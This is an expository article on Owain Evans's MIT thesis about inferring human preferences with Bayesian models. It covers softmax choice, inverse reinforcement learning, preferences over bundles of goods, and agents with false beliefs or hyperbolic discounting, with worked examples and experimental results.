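# Owain Evans's MIT thesis on inferring human preferences with Bayesian models

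## The thesis and the problem of inferring preferences from choices

People's choices are evidence about what they value. Economists study choices to learn how people weigh work against leisure, and engineers who build recommendation systems study them to decide which film or job to suggest. But this evidence can mislead. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who only counted choices would conclude that this person prefers smoking to not smoking, and would correctly predict tomorrow's cigarette but be wrong about what the smoker values. Evans's doctoral thesis, completed a year earlier, addressed the same problem of inferring what people want from their choices when some of those choices are mistakes.

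Evans wrote his 131-page thesis, *Bayesian Computational Models for Inferring Preferences* (2015), in MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy, which is probably why the university's catalogue lists the degree as a PhD in linguistics. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists it as a PhD in philosophy. The philosopher Roger White is the only advisor listed in the catalogue, but the CV lists both White, for philosophy of science, and Vikash Mansinghka, for machine learning, as supervisors. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, co-authored related papers, including *Learning Structured Preferences* (Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, 2010).

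According to the abstract, Chapter 1 sets out the concepts and main obstacles in learning preferences from choices. Chapter 2 develops models for people who hold false beliefs or abandon their plans. Chapter 3 deals with preferences over combinations of goods, where the value of one thing depends on what else a person has.

### What Chapter 1 means by a preference

A smoker can say "I'd prefer to quit" and mean it, and a friend can reply that she obviously prefers to smoke. Both are ordinary uses of the word, so Evans adopts what the abstract calls a technical definition, one suited to inference from choices. In the 2016 paper, an agent's preferences are how it ranks outcomes, and a utility function represents this ranking by giving higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. An observer can't see these numbers, only the person's choices, which depend on beliefs and plans as well as preferences.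 Under this definition, the smoker may well prefer to quit, and her behaviour needs some further explanation.

Evans then asks what kind of things preferences should be about. Suppose a shopper takes a green apple from a bowl of fruit. An observer could infer a preference for green apples, or a preference for sourness, which would also apply to gooseberries, even though there were none in the bowl. Psychologists who model preference learning have to settle this before they can calculate anything. In *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2008) start with a utility for each option and then move to utilities for features, so that an option's utility is the sum of its features' utilities. Using features lets an observer make predictions about new objects, but it also commits the observer to a list of features. If sourness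 is not on the list, the observer cannot discover that the shopper likes it. Preferences could also be about whole states of the world, such as the state in which the shopper has eaten something sour and still has money for the bus.

The abstract also separates actual preferences from informed ones. In the usual philosophical sense, a person's actual preferences are those they have now, given their beliefs, and their informed preferences are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts. A later essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), has a fitting example, in which someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. If they falsely believe that it works, they actually prefer taking it to leaving it, but would not if they were better informed. An observer would see the same behavior if the person had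 picked up the wrong pill, or if they wanted the drug for its side effects, in which case knowing that it is ineffective would change nothing.

Chapter 1 also distinguishes basic, or intrinsic, preferences from derived, or instrumental, ones. A basic preference is for something a person wants for its own sake, and a derived preference is for something they want because of what it leads to. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days but be badly wrong about their preferences.

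These two distinctions are connected because most derived preferences depend on a belief about cause and effect. The patient wants the pill because they want to be well and think the pill will help. If they learn that it won't, the derived preference for the pill disappears, but the basic preference for being well remains. So to work out what a person would choose in new circumstances or with better information, an observer has to infer the person's basic preferences from their choices, which requires knowing something about their beliefs.

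### The fields the thesis draws on

The oldest version of this project comes from economics, where the notion of revealed preference is that a person who takes one option when another was available shows a preference for it. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that work in this tradition mostly concerns single decisions. But much of what people do involves a series of decisions. A walk across town to a restaurant, for example, consists of many small choices, most of which make sense only as part of the route.

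Computer scientists took up the sequential version under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which acts as a utility function, and the machine learns how to behave. IRL does the reverse. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They characterise all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal, and there is always more than one. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal. Picking out a sensible reward function therefore requires some criterion besides the behaviour itself.

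In the slides for their conference talk, Evans and his co-authors give a reason for a machine to infer people's rewards rather than just copy what they do. They argue that a utility function is an "enduring cause" of behaviour, while the behaviour is only its contingent effect. If the usual road is closed, for example, a record of someone's past turns is of little use, but knowing where they were trying to go still helps.

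Cognitive scientists used similar mathematics for a different purpose, to explain how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that a person watching someone else has a rough model of how people plan, and runs it in reverse. In this method, which they call Bayesian inverse planning, an observer infers an agent's preferences by asking which ones would make the observed actions probable, under some model of how the agent plans. They compare this to vision, which researchers sometimes describe as inverse graphics because graphics produces an image from a scene and vision has to recover the scene from the image. In their experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where the figures were heading, and the researchers compared those judgments with the output of several planning models.

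The thesis belongs to all three traditions, and for a single choice they come to much the same calculation.

### The basic inference, step by step

Before seeing any choices, the observer assigns a probability, called the prior, to each hypothesis about the person's utilities. The observer then works out each hypothesis's likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choice if that hypothesis were true. Following Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses, so that the results add up to one. These results are the observer's revised probabilities, called the posterior.

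The likelihood is where the assumptions about human behaviour go in. If people always took the best option, one banana would refute for good the hypothesis that somebody prefers apples, and that is far too harsh. The standard remedy is softmax choice, in which better options are more probable but not certain. If option *i* has utility *uᵢ*, then

P(choose *i*) = exp(α*uᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(α*uⱼ*)

where the sum runs over everything on offer and α is the noise parameter. At α = 0 the person picks at random. As α grows, the choices get closer to perfect maximisation. (The name is a little confusing, since a higher noise parameter means less noise.)

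Suppose an observer is considering only two hypotheses about a colleague. The first is that apples are worth one unit of utility more to her than bananas, and the second is that they are worth one unit less. The observer gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and α is 1.

If the first hypothesis is true, the probability that she takes an apple is *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73. If the second is true it is 1/(*e* + 1), about 0.27. She takes an apple. The posterior probability of the first hypothesis is

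(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

The next day she takes an apple again. Yesterday's posterior is today's prior, so the calculation becomes

(0.73 × 0.73) / (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27) = 0.88.

Each apple multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by *e*, about 2.72, and each banana divides them by the same amount. A banana on the third day would return the observer's probability for that hypothesis to 0.73. Only the difference between the number of apples and the number of bananas matters, not their order.

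The size of each step depends on α. With α at 3, a single apple would have raised the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.95, because a careful chooser's choices are stronger evidence of her preferences. With α at 0, it would have stayed at 0.5 no matter how many choices she made. Doubling every utility and halving α leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so nobody can tell from choices like these whether a person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has mild preferences and chooses carefully.

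The options a person had matter as much as the one they chose. Lucas and colleagues show this with an experiment that Kushnir and colleagues ran on three- and four-year-olds. A puppet called Squirrel took five red discs from a box of toys. The box held only red discs for one group of children, 50% red discs for a second and 18% for a third. The children then gave Squirrel a toy, choosing among a red disc and two alternatives, and did this twice with different objects. On average they picked the toy Squirrel had been taking 0.96 times out of two in the first group, 1.29 in the second and 1.67 in the third. Softmax inference predicts this increase. If Squirrel had no preference, there would be only about two chances in ten thousand of taking five red discs in a row from the 18% box, whereas taking five from a box of only red discs is no evidence of a preference.

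Lucas and colleagues drew a million sets of utilities from a prior and weighted each by how probable it made Squirrel's choices. The model's predictions correlated with the children's behaviour at 0.93. The clear exception was the all-red box, where the children still favoured red discs although the model predicted no such preference. Perhaps the children assumed that Squirrel could have left the box alone and done something else. When the researchers added one unseen alternative to each of his choices, the correlation rose to 0.95. This small change shows how much an inference about preferences can depend on the observer's guess about what the options were.

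### Why random noise is a poor model of human error

Softmax choice has several advantages. Lucas and colleagues note that it follows from ordinary utility maximisation if a certain kind of random noise disturbs the utilities, and that models built on it have generally done well in marketing and econometrics. It can also account for slips and passing whims. It remains one of the most common assumptions in IRL, where it is often called Boltzmann rationality, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a mathematical study of what happens when such assumptions are false.

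But softmax errors are independent of one another, so they tend to cancel out over many choices, and the smoker's errors do not. Suppose the observer in the fruit example watches her instead of the colleague. On one hypothesis, smoking is worth one unit more to her than abstaining, and on the other it is worth one unit less. After ten days of cigarettes, the odds are *e*¹⁰ to one, about 22,000 to one, that she prefers to smoke. This conclusion is wrong, and the observer becomes more confident in it with each further day that she smokes.

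Letting the observer also learn the noise level doesn't fix the inference. A softmax chooser never has more than a 50% chance of taking the worse of two options, however noisy she is. If the smoker prefers to abstain, the model can at best treat her as choosing at random, which gives ten cigarettes in ten days a probability of about one in a thousand. A preference for smoking easily explains the same record.

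Human mistakes often persist in this way. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a summary of a research project that followed the thesis, notes that people plan worse routes than Google Maps does because they cannot compare as many paths. A commuter who has never found the quick way to work will take the slow way every morning, and an observer who assumes good planning up to random noise will start to suspect that the commuter prefers the slow way. Steinhardt and Evans add the example of a person who keeps forgetting a password. An observer whose model leaves out forgetting might think that resetting passwords is the person's goal.

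In the 2016 paper, Evans and his co-authors respond by modeling particular kinds of error in the agent, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting (a way of weighting rewards that makes near-term ones disproportionately tempting). The observer then infers the errors and the preferences together. A month of smoking might now be evidence of strong temptation, which leaves open the possibility that the smoker wants to quit. The drawback, which Evans acknowledges in the thesis abstract, is that preferences become harder to infer even when a person's beliefs only *might* be inaccurate. Someone with accurate information and no weakness of will, who smokes because she likes it, behaves the same way, so an observer who allows for temptation can be less sure of her preferences too.

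## Learning preferences over combinations of goods

The colleague in the fruit example valued an apple the same amount whatever else she had, but the value of many goods depends on what else a person owns. A bicycle wheel is worth much more to someone who has a frame than to someone who doesn't. Suppose a cyclist who owns a pair of wheels chooses a frame over a second pair. A year later she owns only a frame, and she chooses wheels over another frame. An observer who assigned fixed utilities to frames and wheels would treat these choices as canceling out, like an apple followed by a banana, and would learn nothing from them, even though anyone who knew she wanted a working bicycle could have predicted both.

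Chapter 3 of the thesis covers this problem. According to the abstract, Evans uses simple functions from microeconomics to model how outcomes combine, infers the preferences of people who choose between combinations, and compares the results with data from two applications, which the abstract doesn't name. Bergen and colleagues had set out the same approach in a 2010 paper, which gives the mathematics. They assign utilities to bundles instead of single goods. The bundle (A, B) contains A units of one good and B units of another.

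### Three ways for goods to combine

Two brands of cherry soda are substitutes, since either will satisfy someone who wants cherry soda. For goods like these the utility of a bundle is

u(A, B) = αA + (1 − α)B

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each good counts. (Bergen and colleagues write the noise parameter of softmax choice as β, so α here has nothing to do with noise.) If α is 0.6, another can of the first brand adds 0.6 whether the fridge is empty or full. The feature-based model that Lucas and colleagues applied to Squirrel's toys has essentially this form, with features in place of goods.

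Wheels and frames are complements, which are useful only together and in a fixed proportion:

u(A, B) = min(αA, (1 − α)B)

With A wheels and B frames, the right proportion of two wheels to one frame corresponds to α = 1/3. Two wheels and a frame then have a utility of 2/3. Adding a third wheel alone or a second frame alone leaves the utility at 2/3. Adding two wheels and a frame doubles it.

The Cobb-Douglas function covers goods that work best in some ratio but are still worth having in others:

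u(A, B) = A^α · B^(1−α)

The paper's example is a holiday with some days on the beach and some on a cruise. A whole trip on the beach might get boring, but an extra beach day is still an improvement. With α at 1/2, five days of each give a utility of 5. A sixth beach day adds 0.48 and a seventh adds 0.44, so each extra beach day adds a little less than the one before unless the cruise gets longer too.

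The meaning of α depends on how the goods combine. For substitutes and Cobb-Douglas goods, a higher α means that the first good matters more. For complements, it means that the person needs fewer units of the first good for each unit of the second.

### John's holiday

In one of the paper's scenarios, John and his wife went to the Caribbean last year. For the same price, he could have booked 4 days on the beach and 2 on a cruise, or 3 on the beach and 4 on a cruise. He chose the second package and thought it was the better one. This year he has to decide whether he should book 5 days of each, or 8 on the beach and 2 on a cruise, again at equal prices.

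An observer who knows which function applies still has to estimate α. Bergen and colleagues give the observer a Beta(2,2) prior, which peaks at 1/2 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so the observer expects the two goods to matter about equally but could be persuaded otherwise. Under this prior, the probability that α is below *x* is 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

Suppose beach days and cruise days are substitutes. The package John took has a utility of 3α + 4(1 − α), or 4 − α, and the one he turned down has a utility of 4α + 2(1 − α), or 2 + 2α. The first is larger only if α is below 2/3, which has a prior probability of 0.74. This year, 5 days of each have a utility of 5 whatever α is, and the other package has a utility of 2 + 6α, so John prefers 5 and 5 only if α is below 1/2. Every value below 1/2 is also below 2/3, so last year's choice raises the probability that he prefers 5 and 5 from a prior of 0.50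 to 0.50/0.74, or about 0.68.

This calculation ignores noise, but with the paper's noise parameter of 15, John usually chooses the package he prefers. If α were 0.6, for example, he would have had about a 95% chance of choosing his preferred package last year. Only values of α very close to the thresholds are in doubt.

The other two functions also favour 5 and 5 over 8 and 2. With α at 1/2, the ratio is 2.5 to 1 if the goods are complements and 5 to 4 if they are Cobb-Douglas. Repeating the calculation for each function gives the second column of probabilities below. The last column is for a changed example, in which this year's alternative is 2 beach days and 8 cruise days.

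| If the goods are | Last year's choice implies | Probability of 5 and 5 over 8 and 2 | Probability of 5 and 5 over 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | α < 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Complements | α > 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Cobb-Douglas | α < 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

In the paper's version, the functions give the same prediction with different confidence, but in the changed version they give different predictions about what John will do. If the goods are substitutes, last year's choice suggests that he likes cruising, so he should get as much of it as possible. If they are complements, it suggests that he wants a fairly even mix.

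### What people infer

Bergen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people make this distinction. They recruited 480 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and wrote 11 scenarios like John's. Three involved Cobb-Douglas goods, four substitutes and four complements. Every scenario came in 16 versions, with the same 16 sets of quantities used each time, so people who attended only to the numbers would have given the same answers whether the story was about soda or bicycles. Each participant answered five or six questions, giving roughly 15 answers for each of the 176 combinations of scenario and quantities.

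In early testing, participants guessed that larger bundles cost more, so the researchers added a statement that the prices were equal. They dropped one other scenario in which equal prices made no sense.

They then compared the answers with the predictions of each utility function and of some simpler rules. The Max heuristic assumes a person has one favourite good and always takes the bundle with more of it. The Crude Ratio heuristic treats the ratio in the first chosen bundle as ideal and picks the new bundle closest to it. For John, both heuristics give 5 and 5. The table shows how well each set of predictions correlated with people's judgments.

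| Scenario | Kind of goods | Cobb-Douglas function | Substitutes function | Complements function | Crude Ratio | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Cobb-Douglas | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 3 | Cobb-Douglas | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 4 | Substitutes | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Substitutes | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
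| 6 | Substitutes | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 7 | Substitutes | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 8 | Complements | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 9 | Complements | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 10 | Complements | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 11 | Complements | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

People treated complements differently from substitutes. Of the three functions, the complements function fits best in scenarios 8, 9 and 11. It fits poorly in all the substitutes scenarios, where the substitutes function always fits best. The paper does not explain why scenario 10 is an exception.

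The results don't show that people distinguished Cobb-Douglas goods from substitutes. In two of the three Cobb-Douglas scenarios, the substitutes function fits better than the Cobb-Douglas function. But the test was weak, because the two functions make similar predictions for many of these quantities. Even in the substitutes scenarios, the Cobb-Douglas function's predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.69 or more.

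The heuristics are a bigger problem for the claim that people reason like economists. In seven of the eleven scenarios, the better heuristic correlates more strongly with participants' judgments than any of the utility functions does, and in two more it ties with the best of them. The researchers had chosen the noise parameter and the prior to fit these same judgments, and had tuned the heuristics too, so the utility models were not at a disadvantage. The utility models were better at capturing degrees of confidence. Participants thought some choices much clearer than others, but a heuristic only identifies the preferred option. Bergen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a plot of one complements scenario and report a similar pattern in the others.

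They suggest using bundles of different sizes to distinguish the two accounts. For example, John could be offered either 3 beach days and 4 cruise days again, or 6 of each, at the same price. The Crude Ratio heuristic favours the smaller package because it matches last year's ratio exactly, while all three utility functions favour the larger one because it has more of both.

### Later tests with sweets and electric shocks

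Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) ran a harder test of the general method in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. They use "inverse decision-making" to mean the same kind of inference as Bayesian inverse planning, applied to simple choices.

In the main experiment, 85 undergraduates each received cards showing 47 choices. For half of them, the choices were between bags of sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet, X. Taking a single X over a bag of four other sweets is strong evidence, while taking X and three other sweets instead of a single sweet is very weak evidence, because almost anyone would do it. The model's ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98. For the other half, the items were electric shocks at different places on the body, and the question was which shock the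 person making the choices found most tolerable. The correlation for this group was 0.90.

Jern and colleagues also built a rival model from ten surface features of a choice, such as the number of items the person had given up. They fitted it to most of the choices and tested it on five left out of the fitting, over 500 random splits. Its average correlation was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverse model, which had no fitted parameters. A version of the rival with a guard against overfitting reached 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks, nearly matching the inverse model on shocks.

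Individual participants varied more than these averages suggest. Jern, Lucas and Kemp had analysed the same data earlier, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*. They grouped the 39 usable participants in the shock condition by how similar their rankings were. Twenty were in groups that some version of the inverse model fitted best, nine were in groups that surface features fitted better, and ten belonged to no group.

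A second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case that older theories could not settle. One person chooses X alone over two other single sweets, while another chooses X paired with a second sweet over two other pairs. The first person's choice is more direct evidence of liking X, but the second person gave up more to get it. The model slightly favours the first person as the one who likes X more, and so did the participants. In a third experiment, 30 people treated a repeated choice as stronger evidence than the same choice made once. That makes sense if they expect others to choose with some noise, as softmax choice assumes, because a perfect maximiser's second choice would add no evidence to the first.

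This is better evidence for the Bayesian approach than the 2010 experiment, but it comes from the simplest case. The model adds up the utilities of the sweets in a bag, so it treats them all as substitutes. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that adding utilities would fail for a Blu-ray disc and a Blu-ray player. They cite Bergen and colleagues as having found some evidence that people handle such combinations as the model predicts, and they ask for more thorough tests.

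### Knowing which function applies

In all of these calculations about John, the observer already knows how the goods combine. Bergen and colleagues say that they do not model how someone might learn that wheels and frames are complements. They matched a function to each scenario before looking at any choices.

Assuming the wrong function can lead to large errors, and more data may not help. *Learning What Evaluators Value*, a study of modeling how evaluators weigh several criteria, showed this in simulations in 2026. The study fitted a linear model, which in effect assumes substitutes, to data generated from each of the three functions above. On complements and Cobb-Douglas data, the model's error stopped falling after about 400 samples. The study's more flexible algorithm kept improving on all three, though it learned the nonlinear functions more slowly. For complements, the linear model's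 error was 1.2 times the flexible algorithm's with 50 samples and more than 13 times with 1,000.

In principle, an observer could also learn the function from choices, by giving each of the three a prior probability and applying Bayes' rule. But John's choices show that this can be slow. Before last year's booking, the probability that he would take 3 and 4 over 4 and 2 was 0.74 if the goods were substitutes, 0.65 if they were complements and 0.79 if they were Cobb-Douglas goods. After seeing him make that choice, an observer who began with equal probabilities for the three would update them only to 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36. If John then took 2 beach days and 8 cruise days over 5 of each, the probability of substitutes would rise only to 0.52.

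How much an observer can learn also depends on which bundles they see. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) studies consumers who are discovering their own tastes. When utilities add up, these consumers learn most from trying goods one at a time. When goods are complements, trying them one at a time reveals nothing, because wheels without a frame have zero utility, however many there are and whatever α is.

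Young children may face a similar choice between simple and flexible hypotheses. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked the child for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69% of the 18-month-olds'. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains this as a rational response to evidence. A child who has seen few choices does best to assume that everyone likes the same things, and needs to see many more before the idea that tastes differ becomes the better explanation.

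Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, went further by having the observer infer the structure of a desire. Their model builds desires from places to visit and the words "and", "or" and "then", with a prior that gives shorter expressions a higher probability. When someone visits A and afterwards C, the model gives "A then C" a higher probability than "A and C", because a person who wanted both could equally well have gone to C first. In a test with 33 people and 19 pictures of routes, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.92. A version that left out how likely each desire was to produce the route correlated at 0.80. "And" and "or" roughly correspond to complements and substitutes, but they apply to places that a person either visits or doesn't. They therefore have no equivalent of α, which an observer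 needs to predict how John will trade beach days for cruise days.

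## Learning from agents with false beliefs and inconsistent plans

The calculations so far assume that John knows what each holiday package contains and that he follows through on his plans, such as boarding a cruise he has booked. Evans drops both assumptions in Chapter 2 of the thesis. In the 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues build agents who can hold false beliefs or be time-inconsistent, meaning they make a plan and later abandon it without learning anything new. They then compare the model's inferences with people's.

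The agents in the paper walk around a small grid of streets, choosing between a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start, and D2 is just off the direct route to the café. Alice heads for the café by the direct route, then turns off and eats at D2. This is odd whatever she likes best, because D1 was the closer donut shop and she had nearly reached the café. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids D2.

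### An agent without biases

Evans and his co-authors start with an agent who knows the map and plans well, apart from some noise. If *s* is the agent's position and *a* is a possible step, then

C(*a*; *s*) ∝ exp(α EU*ₛ*[*a*])

EU*ₛ*[*a*] = U(*s*, *a*) + E[EU*ₛ′*[*a′*]]

The first line is softmax choice, with α again as the noise parameter. The second gives the expected utility of a step, which is the immediate utility plus the average expected utility over the next position *s′* and the next step *a′*. To calculate this, the agent has to predict its next step. This agent predicts correctly because it assumes its future self will choose according to the first formula, and its future self does choose that way.

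### Why plans change

Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a higher *k* means more impatience. The conference slides by Evans and colleagues describe an agent who prefers $80 in eight days to $70 in seven. With *k* at 1, the two rewards are worth 8.89 and 8.75 today. On the seventh day, the $70 is worth 70 and the $80, still a day away, is worth only 40, so the agent takes the $70.

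Exponential discounting, the usual alternative in economics, multiplies value by the same fraction for each day of delay. If the fraction is 0.9, then on the seventh day the $80 is worth 72 and the $70 is worth 70. A week earlier, both values are smaller by the same proportion, so the agent prefers the $80 at both times and keeps to its plan. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* refers to a large literature in which people discount money hyperbolically, but notes that researchers have questioned whether such choices measure time preferences.

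The same reversal can happen on a walk. In this example, with numbers that are not from the paper, *k* is 1 and there is no noise. A donut shop worth 10 is three steps from the start, on the direct route to a café worth 24. The café is six steps away by this route and eight by a detour that avoids the shop.

| Steps taken on the direct route | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
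| 0 | 10/4 = 2.50 | 24/7 = 3.43 |
| 1 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 24/6 = 4.00 |
| 2 | 10/2 = 5.00 | 24/5 = 4.80 |
| 3 (at the shop door) | 10/1 = 10.00 | 24/4 = 6.00 |

The café is ahead at the start, but the donut overtakes it one step before the door.

Evans and his co-authors also split each restaurant's utility into a part that arrives immediately and a part that arrives one step later. This lets the model represent food that people enjoy and then regret. A donut worth 10 when eaten and −8 one step later has a total utility of 2, but the agent values it at 10 − 8/2, or 6, at the door and at 0.9 from three steps away.

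### Naive and Sophisticated agents

The agent's behaviour depends both on how it discounts and on whether it foresees the reversal. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin drew this distinction in 1999. The lecture notes *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) summarise their three types: a person whose preferences are consistent over time, a sophisticated person who is inconsistent and knows it, and a naive person who is inconsistent but doesn't expect to be.

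In the 2016 paper, the time-inconsistent agent's expected utility is

EU*ₛ,d*[*a*] = U(*s*, *a*)/(1 + *kd*) + E[EU*ₛ′,d+1*[*a′*]]

The Naive agent assumes its future self will choose *a′* using a delay of *d* + 1, while the Sophisticated agent assumes a delay of 0. When either agent actually takes a step, *d* is 0.

In the illustration, the Naive agent imagines standing at the shop door three steps from now. It keeps the delay at 3, so it compares 10/4 with 24/7, as it does at the start, and expects to walk past. When it arrives, it compares 10 with 6 and goes in.

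The Sophisticated agent sets the delay to 0 for the imagined choice, so it compares 10 with 6 and predicts that it will eat the donut. But it still discounts that outcome from the present, which makes the direct route worth 10/4, or 2.5. The detour is worth 24/9, or 2.67, so the agent takes it.

The Sophisticated agent foresees its own impatience but is just as impatient as the Naive agent. If roadworks closed the detour, it would head for the donut from the start, even though it ranks the café higher. It would do the same with the detour open if the café were worth only 20, since 20/9 is less than 10/4. A Naive agent with those utilities would set out for the café but also end up with a donut. If the café were worth more than 40, both agents could walk past the donut shop.

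The Sophisticated agent takes the two extra steps to keep itself away from temptation. People do similar things, for example by hiring a personal trainer to get them out of bed at six. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) uses this example and points out that a rational agent would never do it, because it could just carry out yesterday's plan. The paper explains such behaviour as a conflict between a mental system that favours immediate gratification and another that considers the long term, so hyperbolic discounting is only one possible explanation for Beth's longer route.

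### Adding false beliefs

The last addition is an agent who may be wrong about the world. Instead of knowing the true state, the agent assigns a probability to each possible state, such as the noodle shop being open or closed. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and it averages expected utility over the states it considers possible. Suppose Beth is 90% sure that the noodle shop is open, and from the corner she sees a dark window. If open shops have dark windows 10% of the time and closed ones 80% of the time, her confidence falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or 53%, and she might well keep walking towards the shop.

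This agent can start with a false belief, but it always draws the right conclusions from what it sees. The model doesn't cover people who ignore or misread evidence.

### The agent as a program

Evans and his co-authors wrote these agents in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program contains random choices, and inference software can run it "backwards" from observed outputs to likely causes. Leaving out uncertainty about the world, the Naive agent needs just two functions. In simplified form:

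```
choose(state, delay):
    give each action the weight exp(α × value(state, action, delay))
    pick an action at random, in proportion to its weight

value(state, action, delay):
    if the walk is over, return 0
    reward = utility(state, action) / (1 + k × delay)
    next = the state that this action leads to
    a = choose(next, delay + 1)
    return reward + the average of value(next, a, delay + 1)
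```

Each function calls the other, because the agent needs to know a step's value to choose it and needs to predict its later choices to work out that value. The calls stop when the walk ends. To make the agent Sophisticated, a programmer only has to change `choose(next, delay + 1)` to `choose(next, 0)`.

The thesis abstract describes this kind of implementation as concise and extendable. To study another bias, a researcher rewrites the agent, and the software computes what that change implies for inferring preferences. Others have since applied inverse planning to different biases. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate biases in what people pay attention to during everyday tasks such as driving.

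Written this way, the program would repeat a lot of work. An agent who can step left, step right or stay put has 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves, but they end in only 21 different places. Evans and three co-authors describe a solution in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, a later online book. The program stores the result of each function call and reuses it when the same call recurs. The running time then grows polynomially with the number of states and steps, rather than exponentially.

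Even so, hyperbolic agents take a lot of computation to model, and the extra accuracy is not always worth it. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, simulated software that nudges hyperbolic discounters towards a goal, such as doing their physiotherapy. When the software had to learn how its environment worked, it did better with a well-chosen exponential model of these people than with the true hyperbolic one. But the software only had to decide when to step in. Working out what somebody wants is a different task, and an exponential model could not explain why Alice behaves as she does.

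### What an observer can infer

The observer's hypotheses now cover everything unknown about the agent:

θ = (p(*s*), U, Y, *k*, α)

As with the apples, the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's starting beliefs, utilities, type (non-discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), impatience and noise. Evans and colleagues give each component a uniform prior within fixed limits, divide the continuous ones into a grid of values, and have the computer go through the combinations.

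The illustration shows why the observer has to infer impatience and preferences together. Suppose the observer knows that *k* is 1, that the donut is worth 10 and that a noiseless agent set out for the café before giving in. Setting out means the café's value divided by 7 was more than 10/4, so the café is worth more than 17.5. Giving in means its value divided by 4 was less than 10, so it is worth less than 40. With *k* at 0.5 the range would be 16 to 25, and with *k* at 2 it would be about 18.6 to 70. An observer who doesn't know *k* can therefore learn which combinations of impatience and preference fit the walk, but not the exact value of either.

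Noise is the alternative explanation for stopping at the shop door. With α at 1, a Naive agent with the original utilities stops there with a probability of about 0.98, compared with less than one in a million for an agent who doesn't discount.

The observer also needs evidence that the agent was heading for the café, since anyone who wanted a donut all along would take the same three steps. On the paper's map, D1 provides that evidence, because Alice could have gone there for a donut instead. Under the model, her walk implies that she is either very noisy or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut.

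Beth's walk is more ambiguous, partly because the noodle shop is closed. If she is Sophisticated, she must like the café enough, relative to her impatience, not to go straight to a donut shop, but not so much that she could take the direct route without stopping for donuts. But she may have been going for noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. If the model assumes she strongly believed it was open, her route is best explained by a high utility for noodles. If it assumes she didn't, the route gives no information about how much she likes them. The explanation matters to anyone who wants to help her, because telling her the opening hours would save her a walk if she wanted noodles but make no difference if she was avoiding donuts.

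In a third example, the observer sees the same agent on three walks. The agent eats a donut twice and goes to the café once, by Beth's long route. The observer from the fruit example, who allowed only for noise, would give a probability of 0.73 that the agent prefers donuts. The paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café. The agent could want to eat at the café and know that it can't always get there without giving in, rather than prefer donuts and choose noisily.

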